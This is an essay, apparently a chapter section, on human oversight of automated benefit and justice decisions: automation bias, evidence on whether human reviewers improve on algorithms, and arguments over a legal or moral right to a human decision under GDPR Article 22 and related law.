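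Green would require an agency to explain in writing why a system suits the decision, and to show by experiment that the people who will oversee it can do so, before relying on their oversight. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people unless careful research showed that an algorithm helped them. Decisions about "good cause" would probably fall into this group. Green's reason is that algorithms apply predetermined rules, which is less true of a language model than of a risk score. But agencies should test their reviewers whichever kind of system they use.

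### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In a simulated engine fire in 1992, three-quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's advice to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at contrary evidence within reach. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. If Carla has time to open the claimant's note but doesn't, her bias is weak. If she reads it, concludes that nursing the brother was good cause, and still signs the refusal because the system is usually right, her bias is strong.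 The paper treats weak bias as negligence and strong bias as deference. Neither description fits a caseworker with one minute per file. She couldn't realistically have used the evidence, so the fault lies with whoever set her workload.

In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect computer advice led them to make the errors it suggested 65.8 per cent more often, partly because they checked less. In another, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with an AI system. They replaced their own estimate with the system's in 67 of 560 cases, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

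A critic could say that the pathologists were rational, since Raz's account of authority recommends following a more reliable judge. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people trust a system too much whenever their trust exceeds what its performance warrants, however unsure of themselves they are. The pathology results support this only weakly, because a gap of 38 to 29 could be chance. A trust game gives better evidence. Among participants who had judged that another player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice to cooperate supposedly came from an AI. Advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

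Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that a reviewer in a high-stakes case has a duty to justify the decision with reasons specific to that case. "The system is usually right" doesn't explain why this claimant lacked good cause. They think a mistake by a reviewer who defers to the system is morally worse than the same mistake by a system that people openly allowed to decide. The claimant loses the same money either way, but when a reviewer defers, the agency also gives the false impression that a person judged the claim.

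### Whether reviewers improve on the system

A waiver decision has two possible results, so overrides reduce errors overall only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. Suppose that in 100 files the system gets 5 wrong and Carla, the reviewer, gets 12 wrong, never the same ones. She is then right in only 5 of their 17 disagreements, and if she overrode the system every time they disagreed, 12 decisions would be wrong instead of 5. But if she overrides it only in the four cases where she feels surest, and is right in three of them, the number of wrong decisions falls from 5 to 3.

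Experiments suggest that a person deciding with an AI's help often does worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. The losses came in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

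The results depended on who was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 55 per cent of the time. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 69 per cent of the time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, human review works worst for decisions that the system makes better than the staff, which is where the performance argument is strongest.

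In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. They drew on 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though few of the experiments had tested the AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task.

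People can also contribute by working separately from the machine. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (Max Planck Society) describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and machines made different errors. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a breast-screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and patients had further tests if either raised a concern. This detected cancer better than two radiologists did, and saved time. The housing agency could similarly have Carla decide before she sees the system's answer, and send their disagreements to the senior panel. It would also have to stop her from revising her answer afterwards, since the pathologists had views of their own and still gave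 some of them up.

### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who had ample authority to disagree with an algorithm and often did. It estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, and compared this with each judge's record. The comparison held the number of releases fixed so that judges wouldn't look less skilled just for being more lenient.

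When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The 10 per cent who beat it had no more experience than their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

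Some caseworkers may therefore notice what a system misses, but an agency can't assume that Carla is one of them. It could find out by having the senior panel check a sample of her overrides.

Angelova and colleagues could count mistakes because the law, as in New York, told the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may have other aims when sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia departed from risk scores systematically, in ways that suggested such aims. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that these judges were lenient towards young defendants despite high scores. If the judges thought that young people were less to blame for their crimes, this was a moral judgement that no record of later offences could prove wrong. It also had a drawback, because the scores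 brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude from a wider review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. So automation bias is not inevitable, and judges who are used to deciding for themselves often ignore a score. The review also concludes that researchers know little about when overriding a score helps.

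### What college advisers added

In a trial at Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of doing badly, and specially trained advisers used their discretion to decide how to respond. The advisers reviewed the students' progress and met them regularly. Students in the programme earned higher grades than a control group and were more likely to graduate. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked in *Discretion in the Loop* what the advisers had contributed.

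Researchers paired students whose administrative records were nearly identical and tested whether the advisers' actions were still related to how the students did later. Five of the 20 types of action were, which suggests that the advisers knew or did something that the records couldn't explain. Those five types made up 67 per cent of the advisers' actions, but this doesn't prove that the advisers targeted two-thirds of their help well. For example, students who ask for advice about next term's courses probably already plan to return.

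The advisers' notes make the explanation more convincing. One adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another asked to meet a student who was staying with friends and family because their mother had no permanent home. An alert could show that a student was in trouble, but the adviser had to find out why and choose a response. In the late-form case, Carla would do similar work if the system flagged a note containing only "family illness" and she phoned to ask what had happened.

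Advising students is easier than deciding benefit claims in one respect, because a student has less reason to mislead someone who is offering help. Advising also takes time. Advisers in the programme had about 150 students each, whereas the university once had 700 students per adviser. None of the ten other institutions in the trial achieved the same gains, and many couldn't keep enough advisers.

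### How long use can change a reviewer

A reviewer who starts out capable may not stay that way. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, while an AI system usually gives no sign that it is failing, so people have trouble telling when to stop and think. They can also lose their own skills. Auditors who had mostly worked with audit-support software were less able to do the work themselves than others with similar experience, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI.

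Buijsman and colleagues also argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if the person could become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are. In one experiment, people wrote about whether social media was good for society with help from a language model that researchers had slanted towards one side. Their opinions afterwards tended to match the slant. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

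If Carla signs refusals every week for five years for people who nursed siblings, she might come to see caring for a sibling as a weak excuse without ever having considered the question. Her agreement would then be useless as a check on the system. The evidence for this slow change is thin because the experiments were short. Colleagues and manuals also influence caseworkers without their noticing, but a single system would push everyone in the agency in the same direction.

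### Conditions for real discretion

A person decides a case when the outcome depends on their own assessment of the reasons. To make that assessment, Carla needs information about the claimant, enough time to think about it, and the competence to recognise a good excuse and notice when the system has gone wrong. She also needs the authority to depart from the system's answer, so that her conclusion can change the result. If she knows that disagreeing will damage her career, she may sign off on the system's answer out of fear, even when she has concluded that it is wrong.

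| Condition | How the housing agency could fail to meet it | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Carla has one minute per refusal | About 20 minutes for an ordinary file, and more for a difficult one |
| Information | She sees a score and a code for the type of excuse | She sees the note and documents, and can telephone the claimant |
| Competence | She has only ever checked the system's answers | She regularly decides cases without it and learns how the senior panel would have decided them |
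| Authority to depart | The manual forbids her to change a refusal | She can grant any waiver that the law allows |
| No penalty for departing | Each override means extra paperwork and a lower performance rating | Agreeing takes as much explanation as disagreeing, and her rating doesn't depend on how often she agrees |

The agency could easily overlook the last condition. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe how a recommendation meant only to inform can become a default, with bad consequences for anyone who departs from it. American doctors face this with NarxCare, a system that scores patients for possible opioid addiction. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises may become known as overprescribers and risk losing their licences. They formally have the authority to prescribe more, but they have a strong reason not to.

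The agency can still hold Carla responsible for bad decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their work. But the agency has to treat a wrong refusal she approved as seriously as a wrong waiver she granted. If it investigates only overrides, agreeing with the system will always be safer for her.

Meeting these conditions costs money. If the system refuses 6,000 of the 20,000 people who send late forms each year, reviewing only the refusals at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job. The agency could afford that, but its reviewers could then correct only wrong refusals, not wrong waivers. The agency also couldn't guarantee that reviewers would use their discretion, since Ana could have all five conditions and still not read the notes.

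### Blame without a decision

If Carla, a caseworker, has one minute per file and can't change the result, she doesn't decide anything, even though her name is on the letter. When a newspaper reports that the agency evicted a man's carer, her signature is the easiest human action to find. Her managers and the company that sold the system can both point out that a caseworker approved every refusal.

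Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted elsewhere that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective could have investigated further and deserved some of the blame, but hadn't chosen to use a system that was nearly always wrong.

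Carla is in a weaker position than the detective, because she had no chance to investigate. She may be at fault for keeping quiet about her working conditions, or for letting claimants believe she had considered their notes. But she isn't responsible for misjudging the brother's illness, since nobody gave her the chance to judge it. That responsibility belongs to the people who chose the system, set her workload and limited her powers.

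Officials with real authority can use a system to avoid blame. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common, apparently because judges expected less blame if a released defendant caused trouble. The recommendation may have freed some judges to do what they already thought right, but it could equally protect a judge who hadn't thought about the case. To find out which is happening, an agency has to ask its reviewers for their reasons even when they agree with the system.

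## From a moral reason to a right to a human decision

Suppose the housing agency reforms its reviews. Carla, the caseworker, now has 20 minutes for each refusal, reads the claimant's note and can grant any waiver the law allows. The claimant who nursed a dying brother gets a real human decision, but only because the agency's managers think it is worth the money. If the managers cut the reviews next year to pay for a new roof, the claimant could only object that they had chosen badly. If the claimant had a right to a human decision, the claimant could insist that the agency keep the reviews and pay for the roof some other way.

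### What a right adds to a reason

A good reason to do something for people often doesn't give them a right to it. The agency has good reason to answer the telephone quickly, but a claimant who waits ten minutes can't usually claim a right to a shorter wait. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz held that someone has a right when one of their interests is reason enough to put another person under a duty. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they beat ordinary considerations, so a government may not, for example, jail an innocent person just because it would reassure the neighbours.

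If there is a right to a human decision, the claimant holds it and the agency has a duty to provide one. The claimant's interest in human attention might well outweigh ordinary gains, such as a smaller wage bill or letters that arrive a day sooner. But it is less likely to outweigh a reduction in wrong refusals, because the people who would otherwise lose their rent money are claimants too, and their interest in a correct decision is at least as strong.

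Some arguments for discretion can't give the claimant a right to a human decision because they give the claim to someone else. If the argument is that officials shouldn't sign decisions they haven't judged themselves, the claim belongs to Carla, the official. If it is that citizens can rule themselves only by judging one another, the claim belongs to citizens collectively, and the claimant can't waive it on their behalf. Only an argument about what the agency owes the claimant gives the claimant a right to demand or waive a human decision.

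### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right. It distinguishes three forms: the right to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and to exclude machines entirely from certain kinds of decision.

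If claimants can contest decisions, Carla decides a case afresh when the system refuses a waiver and the claimant objects. She spends time only on people who object, but someone who is ill or ashamed, or who can't follow the letter, may never do so. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions to an Australian consultation on AI, records the view of two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, that human review should be available even when a person made the final decision with AI assistance. That makes sense if the first official may have signed without judging the case.

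An opt-out lets the claimant choose a human decision-maker before the system decides. It suits people who know their circumstances are unusual, and it lets others stay with the system and keep their troubles private from officials. It also encourages people with weak cases to pick whichever decision-maker they expect to fool. And a claimant with rent to pay has little choice if the system takes a day and the human queue takes six months.

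Excluding machines takes the choice away from everyone, including claimants who would prefer the machine. Anyone who defends this exclusion therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on what individual claimants want. That reason could be self-government, or the worry that people in desperate need will consent to anything.

All three forms require a way to tell a human decision from an automated one. *The right to human decision* warns that this distinction is already unclear and that decision-makers that combine people and AI will blur it further. For example, if Carla reads only a language model's summary of the note, she may decide conscientiously but rely partly on details the model made up.

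### What the right would cost in errors

Suppose a national agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions a year. People working alone get 12 per cent of them wrong, and an automated system gets 8 per cent wrong. Excluding the system would mean 1,200 wrong decisions a year instead of 800.

The agency could instead have people review every output. Reviewers would correct some of the 800 wrong answers but also overturn some of the 9,200 right ones. If they correct 30 per cent of the errors (240) and overturn 1 per cent of the right answers (92), 652 decisions are wrong. If they correct only 10 per cent (80) and overturn 2 per cent (184), 904 are wrong, which is more than the 800 without review.

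| Arrangement | Files that people handle | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 800 |
| People alone | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Good reviewers check every output | 10,000 | 652 |
| Poor reviewers check every output | 10,000 | 904 |
| One person in ten opts out | 1,000 | 840 |
| People contest refusals | 460 | 706 |

Because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, reviewers help only if they are more than 11.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If the system's error rate fell to 4 per cent, they would have to be more than 24 times as likely. Reviewing every decision therefore gets harder to justify as systems improve. Research on reviewers gives no assurance that an agency's reviewers will meet this standard.

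The opt-out figure assumes that the people who opt out have ordinary cases. The system then makes 720 errors on the other 9,000 files, and human decision-makers make 120 on the 1,000 they decide. That is 40 more errors than if the system decided every file, but many of them affect people who chose to take the risk.

Suppose officials review only the refusals that people contest. The system refuses 3,000 people, 400 of them wrongly, and wrongly pays another 400. Half of the wrongly refused object, as do a tenth of the rightly refused, so officials hear 460 cases. They reverse 120 of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 26 of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions falls from 800 to 706, with less than a twentieth of the work of reviewing everything. But 280 people are still wrongly denied money, and 200 of them never objected.

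An agency could also use the system's confidence to decide which files people review. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes passing an AI system's low-confidence outputs to a person who may be able to consider further information, and calls this an underdeveloped line of research. If the 1,000 least certain files contained half of the system's errors, and people got 250 of those files wrong, the total would be 650 errors. That is about as accurate as careful review of every file, but people would review only a tenth as many. It doesn't give claimants a right to a human decision, though, because anyone the system wrongly refused with high confidence would never reach a person.

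A right can be justified even if respecting it leads to more errors overall. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people because they demand strong proof, and most people accept this mainly because it protects the innocent from wrongful punishment. Excluding the benefit system would instead expose more people to wrongful refusals so that everyone could have a human decision. On these figures, a right to contest refusals is much easier to defend than a right to a human decision.

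### The law from 1978 to 2018

The European right goes back to a French data protection law of January 1978. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the law barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The ban applied no matter how accurate the computer was, though judges could still consult one. This rule fits best with the idea that people should answer for their conduct to other people.

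A European directive of 1995 extended this limit on courts into a general right against automated decisions about individuals. The think tank FPF (2022) found that authorities rarely enforced it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the right as Article 22. The article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a social benefit.

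Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The consent exception makes more sense if Article 22 protects people's control over their own affairs, which is closer to personal autonomy than to moral autonomy. It would be strange if the article rested on the idea that only people can properly judge people, just as a defendant's consent wouldn't justify a trial by ordeal. The right to express a view protects an interest in taking part. The exception for authorising laws matters most to the housing claimant, because a legislature could authorise the late-form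 system by statute, and the claimant's protection would then depend on the safeguards legislators chose to include.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, to limit the use of risk scores. Loomis had argued that a score drawn from data about groups denied him an individual sentence. The decision therefore supports individual attention more than a general objection to machines. Huq suggests that the constitutional right to a jury could go further, because if a judge can't take a jury's place, a machine presumably can't either. That argument would rest on judgement by fellow citizens.

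A 2018 Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108+, protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". That wording suggests the aim is to protect an interest in being heard. A language model that read a claimant's note and changed its answer could arguably meet this requirement without any human involvement.

### Recent changes in Europe and Britain

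Organisations could once avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make the final decision. A contributor to Jotwell pointed out this gap while the *SCHUFA* case was pending. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes *SCHUFA* as the first case on Article 22 to reach the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if Carla signs almost everything the late-form system returns, the system's output may count as the decision despite her signature.

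In February 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must put that claim before a court or regulator instead of refusing to answer. These requirements strengthen the right to contest a decision, because people can't challenge reasons they haven't been given.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom its systems suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier,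 as saying that a human should first have reviewed these decisions. The authority enforced Article 22 as a prohibition rather than the opt-out Huq had described, so Uber had to arrange human review whether or not a driver asked for it. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's reply that its policies include human reviews.

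Britain, by contrast, has permitted most significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law now mainly protects the right to contest, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. If a claimant's note about a late form mentions depression, it contains health data, so an agency might avoid the stricter limits by not letting the system read notes at all, which would make its decisions worse.

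The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. An early compromise between member states appeared to drop this change, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it also appears to keep a clarification that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. A lender could then automate nearly all its loan decisions and offer human review only afterwards.

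Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

A separate EU law, the AI Act, classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk and requires effective human oversight of them. The Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes changes to the duties and timetable for high-risk systems. The oversight duty supports safety and accountability, but it doesn't entitle a claimant to have a person look at their file. *AllotNet*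 (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, sets a stricter rule for its system, which may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

### Whether Article 22 has failed

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines the motives behind Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) had already called the right an "unenforceable second-class right".

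The Uber fine shows that regulators can enforce Article 22, and Uber has stopped the practices. But it also shows how little the right may do for an individual. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, the drivers complained in 2020, six years before the fine. A driver who lost their livelihood in 2019 needed someone to review the case that week. The critics are therefore largely right about individual remedies, though "unenforceable" now looks too strong.

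A law's failure doesn't refute the moral claim behind it. Adams-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above each decision instead of relying on someone "in the loop". At the housing agency, caseworkers and claimants might help define "good cause" before the system was used. An official could hear objections after a refusal, and an ombudsman could have the power to halt the whole system. The first and last of these measures would protect claimants as a group. Only the hearing would give an individual claimant something to demand, so this alternative may still need a right to contest.

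### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Insisting on human decisions can harm the people who ask for them. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes far less often.

Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives 1,000 claimants a 70 per cent chance of having good cause, about 700 of them should have it. Calibration alone doesn't make a system good. If 40 per cent of all late claimants have good cause, a system that gives everyone a 40 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish a carer from someone who forgot the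 form on holiday. Huq uses the term more broadly. *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq's requirement that the decision also include "due process, privacy, and equality values".

Huq's proposal has all the parts of a right. The claimant holds it, the agency owes the duty, and the interest in a correct decision is important enough that the agency couldn't buy a worse system just to save money. But the right would be hard for a claimant to use, because showing that the system was badly calibrated would take evidence about thousands of other files. Regulators or claimants' organisations might therefore have to bring most cases. The right also doesn't help a claimant whom a good system has wrongly refused, since showing that the system is right about most people doesn't correct that claimant's decision.

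Huq denies that a flaw in an algorithm makes human review "due", and says that people should get "a better machine decision" instead. But an agency can improve the algorithm and also offer human review. In the example of 10,000 decisions, hearing objections removed 94 errors from a system that was already better than the staff. The case for adding a right to contest depends partly on how well reviewers perform, and Huq's argument allows for such a right where reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

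Coglianese thinks people may one day claim a right to machine decisions. They would already have a case in the example, because a claimant whose agency insisted on human decisions could object to a 12 per cent risk of error when the machine's risk was 8 per cent.

### Shany's case for a new human right

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023), Yuval Shany argued that the right to a human decision was becoming a human right in international law. Everyone would have this right regardless of their status or conduct, and states would have to protect it, including against companies. Shany thinks it would be a new right, because it is hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process.

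Shany looked for three kinds of support: moral claims, an analysis of the problem that justifies the costs, and broad political backing. The moral claims include fears that decisions will be arbitrary and discriminatory, objections to the lack of accountability and participation, and the concern that officials insult people's dignity when they judge their "data shadows". Shany found the political backing less explicit but expected it to grow. China passed a law in 2021 that lets people reject significant decisions made solely by automated means, and an African Union treaty with a similar right came into force in 2023.

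This support may be weaker than it appears. Shany notes that laws differ on whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or a right of appeal. Two governments that endorse "a right to a human decision" may therefore disagree about whether a machine can send someone to prison. Governments can also change their positions, as Britain did in 2026.

Several of the moral claims depend on how systems perform. If the late-form system discriminates less than the caseworkers do, avoiding discrimination is no reason to give people a right to a caseworker. The dignity claim doesn't depend on error rates, but Huq argues that a machine can sometimes protect dignity better than a person can.

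A human right would also have to make sense in a country with few trained officials, where people might wait years for a human decision. Shany accepts that most human rights aren't absolute, so a state could limit this one to protect other people. These limits make a universal right to contest grave decisions plausible, but they do little to support a universal ban on automated decisions.

### Tax, cancer, housing and prison

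The three forms don't suit every decision equally well.

| Decision | Contest before a person | Opt out beforehand | Exclude machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment | Strong case | Weak case | Almost no case |
| Cancer diagnosis | Useful as a second opinion | Strong case | Very weak case |
| Housing benefit | Strong case | Reasonable if people are nearly as accurate | Possible for refusals only |
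| Criminal sentencing | Necessary but not enough | Doubtful | Strongest case |

Most tax assessments apply fixed rules to figures, and a taxpayer has little interest in having a person do the arithmetic. People need to contest an assessment when the figures are wrong or when the law uses a standard such as "reasonable excuse". Letting taxpayers opt out of automated assessment would mainly add cost and might attract people who hope an official will miss something.

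A cancer diagnosis isn't a judgment of the patient's conduct, so arguments about blame and fellow citizens hardly apply. Excluding an accurate system would expose other patients to missed tumours. But a competent adult may refuse even a better test because their own body is at stake, so the opt-out rests on personal autonomy. The patient may also want a doctor to explain the result and discuss treatment, where several choices may be defensible. The hospital can provide that without having the doctor read the scan alone.

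For housing benefit, a right to contest protects claimants at a modest cost, but it misses people who never object. Requiring a person to consider each refusal before it takes effect would protect them too, and would be easier to justify than reviewing every decision. In the example, 400 of 3,000 refusals were wrong, so reviewers would have to be more than 6.5 times as likely to correct a wrong refusal as to overturn a correct one for the review to fix more errors than it introduced. If they reviewed every decision, the threshold would be 11.5 times. An agency could test its reviewers against the 6.5 figure before adopting the rule.

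The case for excluding machines as decision-makers is strongest in sentencing. The court condemns someone's conduct in the public's name, often has several defensible sentences to choose from, and may take away years of the person's life. If defendants had only a right to appeal to a human, the appeal could come after they had spent months in prison. A right to opt out would let the defendant choose who decides, but victims and other citizens also have an interest in who passes sentence. Human sentencing is noisy, however. Courts could reduce the noise while leaving the decision to the judge if software flagged sentences far outside the usual range and the judge had to reconsider them. If judges still imprisoned people unjustly much more often than a machine would, the defendants' claim to a just sentence would count heavily against keeping the decision human.
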